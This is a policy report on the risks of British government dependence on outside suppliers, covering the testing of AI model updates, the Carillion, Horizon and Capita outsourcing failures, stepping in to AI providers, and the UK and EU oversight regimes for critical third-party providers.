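| Claude Code reasons less by default, March 2026 | Tracking the length of answers and the time taken, along with accuracy on difficult cases |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning, March 2026 | Tests that include a break of more than an hour, like a caseworker's lunch |
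| Claude Code gets an instruction to be brief, April 2026 | A large and varied set of difficult test cases |

Sample size matters most for the last row. Anthropic's internal tests had shown no problem with the instruction for weeks, and only a broader set revealed a 3% drop on one measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%, a team would need two separate samples of about 1,800 questions each. GOV.UK Chat's builders scored smaller samples by hand, so even their careful testing might have missed a drop that small. Reusing the same questions makes the comparison more sensitive, as long as nobody has tuned the tool to them.

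If the model had misapplied a rule from the start, none of these comparisons would reveal the error, because its answers would never change. Checking claims under every rule by hand could reveal it, as could a sudden change in refusal rates when the new system replaced the old one.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers treat a model update like any other software update and test it before they rely on it. This works when the provider announces the change and keeps the old version available during testing. When the provider does neither, the department can only switch the tool off or send the affected cases to staff until the provider fixes the fault. Departments could at least share what they find, because one office may dismiss two strange refusals as bad luck, while reports of the same two from ten offices would justify contacting the provider.

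## Public outsourcing failures and the rules that followed

British governments have relied on private contractors for decades, and three of the worst failures show what could go wrong with an AI provider. Carillion, which cooked school meals and maintained prisons, ran out of money. Fujitsu's Horizon system reported false shortfalls in post office accounts, and the Post Office believed the system over the people who used it. Capita took over administering civil service pensions and could not cope with the work. The Cabinet Office wrote new rules for buying services after Carillion's failure, and the Capita contract has tested them severely.

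### Carillion runs out of money

Carillion was a construction and services company that cleaned hospitals, fed schoolchildren, maintained prisons and looked after military housing. It held £1.7 billion of public contracts, according to HuffPost UK's *Carillion Collapse Will Cost Taxpayers 'At Least £148m'*. When it declared insolvency on 15 January 2018, it employed over 18,000 people in the UK.

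Carillion issued its first profit warning on 10 July 2017, six months before it collapsed. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's handling of the collapse of Carillion* found that the scale of the warning surprised officials because it contradicted what the company had been telling them. The Cabinet Office began contingency planning soon afterwards, but the government still went on to finalise deals with Carillion.

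The Cabinet Office rates its most important suppliers for risk. In late 2017 Carillion convinced ministers that giving it the highest risk rating would make matters worse, according to PoliticsHome's *Carillion collapse will cost the taxpayer more than £148m*. The company had a point, since lenders who learn that the government expects a borrower to fail may pull out and cause the failure. But this makes officials afraid to use the warning system when it matters most. The government refused to let Carillion defer its tax bills, although a deferral might have kept it going for a few more months, according to The Construction Index's *Cost of Carillion collapse to taxpayer put at £148m*.

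Carillion had too little cash to pay for an ordinary administration. The Cabinet Office therefore funded a liquidation run by the Official Receiver, a government insolvency official, with the accountancy firm PwC as special managers. Cleaners and cooks kept working in the same buildings while the liquidation team moved their contracts to other employers. The Construction Index put the expected cost at £522 million, including £50 million for PwC, and the net cost to the Cabinet Office at about £148 million. The net figure excludes about £2.6 billion of pension liabilities and private creditors' losses, according to Highways Magazine's *Carillion collapse cost taxpayer £148m*.

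Carillion's collapse disrupted half-finished buildings much more than services that were already running. The Royal Liverpool hospital was due to open in June 2017. By the time of the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the rescue of Carillion's PFI hospital contracts*, it was forecast to open in autumn 2022, five years late, and the cost of building and running it had risen from £746 million to £1,063 million. Private investors and Carillion had borne most of the extra cost so far, so taxpayers expected to pay £739 million, slightly less than originally planned.

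Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, said that when a company becomes a strategic supplier, "dependencies are created beyond the scope of ...". A hospital could have managed its own cleaning contract perfectly and still lost its cleaners because Carillion had lost money on building projects elsewhere.

### Horizon and the Post Office's trust in it

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu and its British subsidiary ICL, in its branches. Horizon recorded every sale and calculated how much cash a branch should hold. The sub-postmasters who ran most branches had to repay any shortfall. Some shortfalls came from faults in the software, but the Post Office treated them as theft or carelessness, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. Parliament quashed most of those convictions through an Act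 in 2024.

A public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal, and that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors.

English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Sub-postmasters had almost no way to supply that evidence because Fujitsu held the technical records. In 2019 the High Court ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". It also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years.

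The Post Office relied on Fujitsu to explain the system as well as run it, so its inquiries into disputed accounts often depended on the company whose software was in dispute. A benefits office that asked its model provider why an AI tool had misread a claim would be in a similar position. It might be worse off, because Fujitsu's engineers could trace a fault through the code, while a model provider often can't explain a particular answer.

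The Post Office found Horizon very hard to replace. It dropped a planned replacement from IBM in 2016. It then tried to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to AWS, but abandoned the attempt in 2022 after spending about £31 million. The estimated cost of building a new system in-house rose from £180 million to about £1.1 billion, and the Post Office gave up on that approach in 2025. Fujitsu was still running Horizon that year, about 25 years after the first branches received it.

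Horizon was hard to replace partly because it handled stamps, banking, bill payments and the accounts for all of them, and a new system had to do all of this from the day a branch switched over. A department that builds one AI tool after another on the same model could face a similar problem, even if each tool would have been easy to move on its own.

Better monitoring of suppliers' finances would have done nothing for the sub-postmasters, because Fujitsu stayed solvent throughout.

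### Capita takes over civil service pensions

Capita, a large outsourcing company, took over the administration of the Civil Service Pension Scheme from MyCSP on 1 December 2025. It had been given two years to prepare. The Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), from a joint hearing of two parliamentary committees on 8 July, records what happened after the handover.

Capita inherited about 86,000 pieces of unfinished work, plus 15,000 unopened emails that contained about 4,000 more. By 30 June, some 287,000 new pieces had arrived and 111,700 in total were outstanding, about twice the normal 55,000. Capita and the civil servants helping it had therefore completed roughly 265,000 pieces in seven months, about 22,000 fewer than had arrived.

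Angela MacDonald, the tax official leading the government's recovery taskforce, gave the committees these figures:

| Type of case, early July 2026 | Outstanding | Long waits |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes for people whose retirement date had passed | 5,700 | All overdue |
| Payments | 3,127 | 1,800 for more than 30 days |
| Bereavement cases with money due | 7,603 | Nearly 2,000 for more than four months |
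| Deaths in service | 618 | 237 for more than four months |
| Ill-health retirements | 429 | 131 for more than two months |

Members can't complete the paperwork for a pension without a quote, and as a result many people had no pension income after they stopped work. The government offered interest-free loans of £5,000, or up to £10,000 in exceptional cases, according to Westminster Brief's *Civil Service Pensions* (2026). By July it had lent about £15.6 million to more than 2,700 people.

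A court ruling on age discrimination had obliged the scheme to offer many members a new choice of benefits, but Capita suspended that work when it took over. PCS Merseyside ARMs' *Pensions Crisis Update 1 Dec* (2026) reports that the remaining 98,000 members may now have to wait until August 2029, and that 9,600 people have died waiting for the choice. PCS is a civil service union that wants the scheme back in public hands, but it takes the new date from a minister's statement.

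Capita is only partly to blame. In their joint statement at the start of the hearing, the committees also held the Cabinet Office responsible and said that many of the problems predated the transfer. The most difficult cases are slow for reasons that no new administrator could fix quickly. According to Vianello (2026), in *Civil Service Pensions Taskforce update #21*, some pension records are wrong and need rebuilding, and some former employers that should confirm a member's dates and salary no longer exist. Officials could have found more of these errors before the transfer, when there was still a working service to fall back on.

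The transfer also depended on technology that did not exist yet. Simon Hoare, who chairs one of the committees, said the government chose Capita mainly for what it said about digital data handling and AI. Andrew Forzani, the government's chief commercial officer, replied that the bid combined systems already in use with new ones Capita promised to develop. Officials accepted strong assurances that the new technology would be ready, and learned after the transfer that it wouldn't be. They could have made the transfer conditional on a working system that had processed real cases, and kept MyCSP in place until then.

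Officials also struggled to tell how badly things were going. Capita counts a request for a quote as complete when it sends the quote, even if the figures later prove wrong. MacDonald said the taskforce tracked complaints about quotes separately, but admitted that it relied on Capita's data to do so. Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, said the department was "not fully confident in the data". The Post Office had likewise relied on its supplier's own data to judge the supplier's work on Horizon.

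By November, Capita was processing most new cases on time and clearing more new quotes and payments than it received, but it still had 30,600 complex cases, 100 more than on 5 October. Vianello's weekly figures imply very different times for clearing them. In the week to 15 November, Capita closed 3,600 complex cases and received 1,800, a rate that would clear the queue in 17 weeks. The next week it closed 1,600 and received 1,500, and at that rate clearing the queue would take nearly six years.

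Capita was also in financial trouble. On 23 November it replaced its chief executive and said it planned to raise about £190 million from shareholders, according to Business Quarter's *Capita plans £190m raise after contract setbacks* (2026). Its shares fell by more than 70% after the announcement, its second profit warning in six months, according to The News International's *Capita CEO exits as shares plunge 70% amid civil service pension failures* (2026). The pension recovery plan accounts for only £15–25 million of the expected £85–95 million drop in 2027 profits, while the loss of two other big contracts accounts for £40 million.

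The government is in an awkward position because penalising Capita further weakens an already weak supplier, although the penalties are small compared with Capita's debts. The government has withheld £10 million, and Capita has accepted a 10% cut in its payments while the service remains poor, according to PCS Merseyside ARMs' *Pensions Crisis Update 28 Oct* (2026). Capita also works for other departments, including DWP. When an MP asked what DWP would do if Capita failed badly on its contracts there, a minister answered on 24 November that the department had continuity plans and "where appropriate, alternative delivery arrangements", according to UK Parliament. The answer did not name an alternative supplier or say how long a switch would take.

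### What the post-Carillion rules require

The Cabinet Office first published its outsourcing rules in February 2019 as the *Outsourcing Playbook*, later renamed the *Sourcing Playbook*. Central departments have to follow them or explain why they haven't. Before outsourcing a complex service, they must compare the cost and risk of buying it with those of running it themselves. They should run a pilot if nobody has outsourced the service before. They must also check whether bidders can afford to do the work, and avoid giving suppliers risks they can't control, a practice that had encouraged firms like Carillion to bid low and hope the work went well.

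A *resolution plan* is information prepared in advance so that services can continue if a contractor becomes insolvent. For critical contracts, the supplier has to show which company in its group holds each contract, who employs the staff, who owns the equipment and which services the group's companies share. An insolvency official who has this information at the start can see whom to pay to keep a service open. The department then writes its own plan for the supplier's insolvency. Capita was one of the companies that agreed to pilot these "living wills" in 2018, so the Cabinet Office ought to know more about Capita's structure than it knew about Carillion's.

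*Step-in rights* let the customer take over all or part of a service, usually at the supplier's expense, until the problem is fixed or someone else takes the contract. The government used such a right in August 2018, when it took Birmingham prison back from the security company G4S. It sent in a new governor and about 30 extra officers and moved out 300 prisoners. The building and most of the staff stayed, and the prison later returned permanently to the public sector.

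| Tool | What it requires | How it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier monitoring | The Cabinet Office tracks the finances and performance of its most important suppliers | Gave six months' notice of Carillion's failure, but officials hesitated to act on it |
| Sourcing Playbook | Departments compare options, test bidders' finances and pilot new kinds of outsourcing | Did not prevent the Capita transfer from going ahead with unfinished technology |
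| Resolution plan | Critical suppliers explain in advance how their services could survive insolvency | Few real tests so far |
| Step-in rights | The contract lets the customer take over the service | Worked at Birmingham prison, but much harder to use for pensions |

Auditors have had few chances to judge resolution plans in a real collapse. Interserve, another big government contractor, went into administration in March 2019, a month after the first playbook came out. Its lenders took over the business the same day and services continued. The services would probably have continued without the new rules, because the lenders wanted a working company. When the construction firm ISG collapsed in September 2024, work stopped on public building sites, including prison projects. As with Carillion's hospitals, the government found it much harder to save unfinished projects than to keep existing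 services running.

The Capita case is better evidence, and it is discouraging because the Cabinet Office both wrote the rules and signed the contract. A month before the transfer, a minister told Parliament that the department had the right to step in after a "catastrophic failure" (Parallel Parliament, *Civil Servants*, 2025). When the service failed, the department instead sent about 140 officials, and later more than 180, to work inside Capita's operation. It also brought in independent auditors to examine Capita's systems (Civil Service World, *Pension scheme crisis*, 2026) and, as the contract allowed, a remedial adviser.

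These measures helped cut average phone waits from over an hour and a half to about three minutes, and the committees' chair thanked MacDonald for preventing a far worse result. But the right to take over a service is of little use without people who can run it, and MyCSP had gone. In the ministerial statement *Civil Service Pension Scheme*, Jameson (2026) called overall performance "unacceptable" and promised to work on a strategy for bringing the scheme back in-house. According to the PCS account, the minister has since said that the government has contingency plans for ending the contract, which he did not reveal, and that "you cannot replace a complex operation overnight".

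The National Audit Office is preparing a report on the transfer for a new committee inquiry (Stapleton, 2026, *Public Accounts Committee launches probe into civil service pensions crisis*). The report should help show whether officials ignored the rules or followed them and still failed. Meanwhile, the government has told departments that spend over £100 million a year to write five-year insourcing strategies, according to UK Parliament.

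### Stepping in to an AI provider

These tools would work reasonably well if the hypothetical benefits agency's integrator went bankrupt. If the agency owned the code and held the cloud accounts in its own name, it could hire the integrator's engineers or find another firm to hire them. The case summariser would keep running in the meantime, and the main risk would be a fault that nobody left at the agency understood.

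The provider of the model is a different matter. To take over Carillion's work, the government needed cleaners, kitchens and money for wages. To take over a *closed model*, one whose provider keeps its trained parameters secret, the agency would need:

- the parameters themselves, or *weights*, which are the provider's most valuable property and serve all its other customers
- enough specialised computing capacity to run a very large model for 20,000 cases a day
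- the software that runs the model efficiently and filters its answers
- engineers who know how all of this fits together.

No ordinary service contract gives a customer the model's weights or the computers and staff needed to run it, and no provider is likely to hand over its weights because one customer's service has failed. Even if a court ordered the provider to do so, the agency would have to assemble the computers and staff before it could use the model. A step-in clause in the agency's contract could still let the agency take over the integrator's work, but not the model.

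A resolution plan could be more useful, but the current rules might not apply to the provider. They focus on large strategic suppliers and on firms that depend on public contracts. A department that buys through a cloud host, as DWP does for Work Hub, may also have no direct contract with the provider through which to require a plan. The department has little bargaining power either. If British departments together spent $100 million a year on Claude, that would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, based on its latest quarter.

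A model can stay available after its provider becomes insolvent. Large American companies usually keep operating under bankruptcy protection while they renegotiate their debts, and a model with paying customers would be one of a failing provider's most valuable assets. A cloud host that already runs the model in its own data centres would also want to keep selling it. The more likely dangers are slower ones, such as a price rise, the loss of key engineers, or a buyer that closes the products it doesn't want. American bankruptcy law generally lets companies keep using licensed technology they already have when the licensor goes bankrupt, but doesn't force the licensor to keep providing a service, so a department that only sends queries to a model would have no copy to keep using.

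A useful plan for a model provider would therefore differ from Carillion's. It would say whether each cloud host may keep running existing models if the provider becomes insolvent, for how long and at what price, and who would repair faults in that time. Agreeing these terms in advance would be much easier than negotiating them with creditors, and several governments asking together would have a better chance of getting them than one department.

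### What a provider's accounts reveal

Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 gives governments a rare look at the finances of a company whose model they use. Fortune (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports these figures:

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier |
| Growth over the previous quarter | About 47%, down from about 144% the quarter before |
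| Operating result | Loss of $567 million, after a profit in the second quarter |
| Net loss | $23.3 billion |
| Future spending commitments | About $895 billion |

The net loss is the least useful number for a customer, although it looks the most alarming. Most of it is an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. Such charges typically grow when the company's value rises, and they don't use any cash. An automatic alarm for large losses suits a contractor with thin margins, but here it could go off because investors had become more optimistic about the company.

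The operating loss is a better guide to how the business is doing. It was a little over 3% of revenue, and the company blamed it mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing capacity. A company growing this fast could plausibly return to profit by getting cheaper capacity or raising its prices. For a public customer, the possibility of a price rise matters more than that of bankruptcy, especially if the customer is paying an introductory price.

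The spending commitments deserve the most attention. Anthropic has promised to spend about 13 times its annual revenue, which is $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. The risk depends on how soon the payments fall due and whether growth continues. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, the company would owe $89.5 billion a year, well above its present revenue. One more quarter of 47% growth would lift revenue to about $100 billion a year, enough to cover the payments but little else. If growth stopped, the company would have to renegotiate, borrow or find new investors.

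An official could learn from this that Anthropic is in no obvious immediate danger and that its future depends unusually heavily on growth. The official could not learn even that much about a provider that publishes no accounts. The same information might also give enough warning to act, but a department that waited for a profit warning before looking for another model might be slightly too late. Carillion's customers had six months between the first profit warning and the collapse, and the Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude.

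But officials could not have foreseen most of the failures that have interrupted AI services by reading the providers' accounts. Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly when the US government ordered it to suspend Fable 5, and Microsoft was one of the richest companies in the world when its Swedish AI services went down. A balance sheet also wouldn't show that a model had started applying a rule incorrectly. Accounts may not reveal financial trouble either. Government officials had been reading Carillion's accounts and the company's reassurances, but its profit warning still surprised them.

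### Outsourcing that worked and public projects that didn't

Failures alone are a poor basis for judging outsourcing, because successful contracts rarely prompt inquiries. In *Government outsourcing* (2019), the Institute for Government, a British think tank, found that contracting out waste collection, cleaning, catering and maintenance had generally worked, saving money without an obvious loss of quality. Contracts for probation, which supervises offenders in the community, went badly enough that the government ended them early.

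In-house projects can also fail. Examples include the Post Office's attempt to replace Horizon and the farm subsidy system that the environment department and the Government Digital Service built. The subsidy system worked so poorly that in March 2015 officials withdrew the online application and asked farmers to fill in paper forms, which was possible because the paper process was simple enough to revive. The National Audit Office later described deep rifts among the programme's leaders.

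Bringing pensions back in-house would mean another transfer, with the same faulty records and thousands of unfinished cases to move. Ministers would gain direct control over staffing, which PCS wants, but they would be repeating the hardest part of the job less than two years after it went wrong. If they go ahead, they would be wise to move the work in stages and keep Capita running each part until the new team has shown it can cope.

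Cleaning and catering are easier to outsource than pension administration because the customer can describe the job in a few pages, anyone can see within a day when the contractor has done it badly, and several local firms could take over next month. AI models are easier to replace than pension administrators, since several companies sell models that could summarise a benefits claim. Their mistakes are hard to spot, however, because a summary that leaves out a disabled child's allowance looks just like a good one. The hypothetical agency could test every candidate model on the same past claims it would use to detect silent changes. It could then judge its supplier independently, which neither the Post Office nor the Cabinet Office could do.

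## How financial regulators designate and oversee critical providers

Since 2017, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, has monitored the risk created when many firms depend on the same supplier. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few suppliers could make the system less stable unless regulators oversaw them directly, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024).

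### How a company becomes a critical third party

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created the British regime by adding a chapter to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. The Treasury can now designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if it believes that a failure in the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury has to consider how much essential activities depend on the services, and how many and what kinds of firms use them.

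The process usually starts with a recommendation from the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. The Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) explains how they choose. They look first at concentration, taking into account whether a supplier's customers are important to the financial system. They then consider whether trouble at the supplier could spread between firms, and how fast. They can also consider other factors, such as a lack of alternatives with enough spare capacity. They may still not recommend a supplier whose service is essential to one bank if few others use it. They don't usually recommend a supplier if they or another British authority already supervise the resilience of its services.

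The Treasury expects each case to take about six months. It writes to the company, which usually has three months to respond, and generally decides whether to designate it within another three. The Treasury designates a company through regulations that Parliament neither debates nor approves. It can also designate a company that the regulators haven't recommended, and it can remove a designation.

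The UK government announced the first four designations on 10 July 2026 in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, and they took effect three days later. The companies are Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. Oversight covers only those services to finance whose failure could threaten the financial system. If one data centre serves both a bank and a benefits office, the regulators are responsible only for protecting the bank.

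Each designation applies to a single legal entity rather than a whole corporate group, so the regulators' rules bind Microsoft's Irish company but not its American parent. The Act narrows this gap by letting regulators demand information from other companies in the group and commission expert reports on them.

The Treasury was slow to use its new power. The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but for more than 18 months they applied to nobody. The AWS and Azure outages of October 2025 happened during that time. The designation process explains about six months of the delay. A lack of data might explain more, since firms will not have to follow the regulators' new rules for reporting their suppliers until 18 March 2027, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). But the Treasury eventually went ahead without those reports, and British banks' heavy reliance on Amazon and Microsoft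 was already well known.

### Six rules and eight requirements

A designated provider has to follow six *fundamental rules*, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* summarises. The provider must:

1. act with integrity
2. use due skill, care and diligence
3. act prudently
4. have effective strategies and systems for managing risk
5. organise and control its affairs responsibly
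6. deal openly with regulators and tell them anything they would reasonably expect to know.

The first five rules apply only to systemic services, while the sixth covers everything the provider sells to financial firms. The regulators originally proposed applying all six to every such service. In the consultation, 23 respondents supported that plan and ten opposed it, according to the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), the policy statement that introduced the final rules. The regulators narrowed the first five anyway because a provider might sell hundreds of services to the sector. The narrower scope is reasonable as long as regulators notice when a minor service becomes an important one.

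Eight more detailed requirements apply to systemic services:

| Requirement | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Governance | Give regulators a contact with real authority, and make clear who is responsible for what |
| Risk management | Manage threats to the service, including its own financial problems |
| Supply chain | Manage risks from its suppliers, with stricter duties for those the service can't run without |
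| Technology and cyber resilience | Take reasonable steps to keep the technology working and secure |
| Change management | Assess and control the risks of changing the service |
| Mapping | Record the systems, suppliers and other resources that the service needs |
| Incident management | Set a limit on disruption and prepare for working with customers and regulators when something breaks |
| Termination | Help customers leave in an orderly way |

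The mapping requirement already covered the kind of system that failed in the AWS outage. During the consultation, two respondents warned that earlier failures had begun in providers' internal systems, such as the domain name system (DNS). The regulators then clarified in November 2024 that providers must map these systems too. Eleven months later, a DNS fault in Virginia disrupted AWS customers around the world. A map alone would not have revealed the timing error that caused the fault, but it could have shown how many services depended on the affected DNS record and prompted a test of what would happen without it.

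For each systemic service, the provider must also set a "maximum tolerable level of disruption", with at least one limit based on time. In the draft guidance, regulators expected these limits to fit the impact tolerances of the banks that use the service, as far as possible. They dropped this expectation after several respondents objected that a provider may not know which parts of a bank depend on it, and that different banks set different tolerances. A provider could therefore set an eight-hour limit for a service that supports a bank's payments, even if the bank can't let those payments be interrupted for more than two hours. The provider has to tell the bank about its limit, but the bank is responsible for closing the gap.

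### Incident reports and self-assessments

A provider has to report a serious incident in stages to the regulators and the affected firms. The first report is due "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline, and speed takes priority over detail. The provider reports again whenever the situation changes significantly, including when it resolves the incident. The regulators expect a final report on causes and lessons within 30 working days of the resolution.

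If AWS had been under these rules in October 2025, it would have sent a first report that Monday morning, another when engineers restored the database's address, and a third when the disruption ended that night. Its final report would have been due on 1 December. Banks would have known sooner whether to wait or switch to their backups. The regulators' draft also covered events that could cause disruption, but six respondents objected that this was too broad and could produce too many reports. The final definition covers only incidents with an actual impact, and providers report near misses in their regular self-assessments.

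The first self-assessment is due three months after designation, which for the first four companies was 13 October 2026. It shows regulators early where a provider falls short, and the provider doesn't have to share it with customers. Later self-assessments are annual, and customers of the systemic services receive the full document with sensitive details removed. The regulators first proposed giving customers only a summary, but changed their minds after four respondents asked for the full document.

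The weakness of self-assessment is that the provider judges its own work. The regulators can check the assessment by asking for internal audit reports, visiting sites or examining one subject in depth. They can also order a *skilled-person review*, in which an independent expert investigates and reports to them. They considered regular outside reviews for every provider but decided to order one only when they see a reason. This costs less, but no independent expert looks for a problem until the regulators suspect one.

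Once a year, the three regulators meet to discuss each provider's main risks and then write to it about what it should fix. They expect open discussion, but providers "should not approach their engagements as a negotiation". Providers must also run tests and joint exercises with customers. Banks don't have to take part in the exercises, so a provider could rehearse a major outage without some of the customers that such an outage would hurt most.

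### What happens when a British provider breaks the rules

The regulators can order a designated provider to do something or stop doing it. They must give reasons, and the provider can challenge the order before a tribunal. If the order is meant to reduce a threat to financial stability, nobody can claim damages from the provider for obeying it in good faith. This protection would matter if, for example, regulators told a cloud company to disconnect one customer to keep its service running for the others.

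If a provider breaks the rules, a regulator can publicly criticise it, or restrict or ban the services it provides to financial firms. The chapter on critical third parties does not list fines among these measures. It also excludes the right to sue for damages that the wider Act gives some people when a company breaks regulators' rules.

The ban would be very hard to use. A regulator must first be satisfied that it wouldn't threaten the financial system, yet the Treasury designated these companies because losing their services could do that. The threat of a ban is therefore less credible for more important providers. Narrower restrictions are more practical. For instance, a regulator could stop Amazon from signing new financial customers for one faulty service while existing customers kept using it and planned a move.

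### How the EU chose its first 19 providers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires every financial firm it covers to keep a register of its contracts for technology services. The three EU authorities for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets (ESMA) use these registers to choose which providers to oversee. They assess each provider with help from national supervisors, and any provider they consider critical can respond before they make a final decision. They published their first list of critical providers on 18 November 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025).

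DORA sets four criteria for designating critical providers, which Morgan Lewis' *DORA* describes as the effect of a large-scale failure, the importance of the firms that rely on the provider, the concentration of that reliance, and how easily firms could replace the service. The European Commission set numerical thresholds for parts of these criteria in a 2024 delegated regulation. Under the first numerical test, the provider has to support critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms in one category, such as banks, and those firms have to hold at least 10% of the category's assets.

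An invented model provider shows how much depends on what firms use a service for. Suppose there are 4,000 banks in the category:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Banks using the model for anything | 2,400 (60%) | 2,600 (65%) |
| Banks using it for a critical or important function | 200 (5%) | 500 (12.5%) |
| Share of all banks' assets held by that smaller group | 6% | 18% |
| First numerical test | Fails on both shares | Passes on both shares |

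In the first year, most banks use the model to draft emails and summarise meetings, which doesn't count towards the test. In the second, 300 more banks start using it to screen payments or approve loans, and the provider passes the test although its total number of customers has barely changed. A regulator who watched only sales would have missed this change. The authorities still have to apply the other criteria, including whether banks could replace the model.

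The test also relies on banks to classify their own functions correctly. If a bank's caseworkers can no longer process loans without a summariser, but the register still lists it as an office tool, the test will understate the provider's share.

The 19 companies on the EU's first list include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as telecoms firms, data-centre owners, consultancies and suppliers of financial data. The list covers a much wider range than the UK's list of four cloud companies, but it still has gaps. It omits Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and had a global outage the day the list came out. CrowdStrike isn't on either list, although the British regulators cited its 2024 failure among the lessons behind their rules. The EU will update its list every year.

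### When a provider refuses to cooperate with the EU

Each designated provider has a *lead overseer*, whichever of the three authorities covers the customers with the most assets. The lead overseer can demand documents, interview staff, inspect premises and recommend changes. The provider pays for this through an annual fee. If the provider is based outside the EU, it must set up a subsidiary there within a year of designation, or financial firms may no longer use its services. The lead overseer can inspect sites outside the EU only if the provider consents and the local authorities don't object. This is a serious limit because a fault at one of those sites can interrupt services inside the EU.

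A provider that withholds documents or blocks an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover until it complies, for at most six months. For a company with annual turnover of €73 billion, or €200 million a day, the maximum is €2 million a day. Over six months that is about €365 million, or only half a percent of annual turnover.

These penalties don't apply to a provider that cooperates with an inspection and then refuses to fix what the inspectors find. Suppose the lead overseer recommends that a cloud company separate the sign-in systems of two regions, so that one fault can't disable both. The company has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain its refusal. If the explanation is poor, the lead overseer can publish the refusal. National supervisors then warn the banks that use the service, and the banks have to take the risk into account.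 As a last resort, national supervisors can order the banks to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts.

Critics are therefore right that the EU's lead overseers can only recommend improvements, although publicity and the risk of losing customers give providers some reason to follow them. The final sanction, an order to banks to stop using a provider, has the same weakness as the British ban and affects the banks first. A bank that needs a year to leave its cloud provider can't safely do so in a month. Such an order would be credible only if most customers already had working exit plans.

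| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice | The three European authorities |
| First designations | Four companies, July 2026 | 19 companies, November 2025 |
| Can a supplier volunteer? | No | Yes |
| Strongest order to the provider about how it runs its service | A binding direction | A recommendation, which the provider can refuse if it explains why |
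| Daily financial penalties | None listed | For obstructing oversight |
| Does the provider report incidents to regulators? | Yes, directly | Not under DORA, where firms report them |
| Last resort | Restricting or banning the provider's services to finance | Ordering firms to suspend or leave |

British and European authorities have agreed to share information about providers they both oversee, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*.

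In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking regulators examine work that an outside company does for a bank as if the bank were doing it itself. They don't have to designate the company first or show that its failure would threaten the whole system. They can therefore examine a small or new supplier without the delay that left the British rules unused for 18 months. But because the power covers work for individual banks, it doesn't by itself create a public list of the companies on which the whole system depends, or require those companies to assess themselves every year.

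### Will banks mistake designation for approval?

The Treasury designates a company because its failure would be dangerous, but customers might mistake designation for a sign of quality, since a company overseen by the Bank of England sounds safer than one that isn't. Twelve respondents to the consultation warned that this "halo effect" could draw even more business to the biggest providers, which would increase the concentration whose risks the regime is meant to reduce.

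The regulators restrict how a provider can advertise its designation. It can say that the Treasury has designated it, but can't suggest that regulators endorse it or that its status gives customers an advantage. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that designation differs from authorisation, the licence that a bank needs to operate. It also says that firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for those suppliers to fail. The Treasury told Parliament the same.

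The regulators' other answer is less convincing. They suggested that the cost of complying might cancel out any commercial advantage from designation, but they also dismissed fears that providers would leave the market by saying the cost would be small compared with what these companies already spend. A cost that small wouldn't make Amazon noticeably less attractive to customers either.

Four respondents suggested letting other suppliers volunteer for oversight so that smaller rivals could gain the same status. DORA allows this, but the British regulators replied that their Act does not. Volunteering would help a small cloud company compete, though it would also strengthen the impression that designation is a prize.

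The best safeguard is probably the regulators' warning that a bank can't justify its choice of supplier simply by pointing to the supplier's designation, but it will work only if supervisors ask for the bank's other reasons. Supervisors should also watch contract negotiations. Morgan Lewis expects some providers to argue that direct oversight already gives customers a degree of assurance, and to try to adapt customers' own inspection rights to it. A bank that gave up those rights would know less about its supplier than before the regime began.

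### Why no AI company is on the British list

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, spent nearly a year examining AI in finance. It received 84 written submissions and corresponded with six large AI and cloud companies. In its report of 20 January 2026, the committee criticised the Treasury for not designating any providers and said it should designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of the year, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The committee also wanted regulators to run AI-specific stress tests.

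The responses came out on 16 April. The Treasury said it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions during 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The Bank of England rejected the committee's description of its approach to AI as "wait and see". Three months later the Treasury designated the four cloud companies. The designations met the deadline but covered only half of what the committee had asked for.

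The committee welcomed the decision. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said there "may come a time" when the government has to consider designating specific AI firms, a milder position than the committee's demand in January. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026), the committee wants the question monitored closely in the meantime. The Treasury intends to designate only a small number of suppliers.

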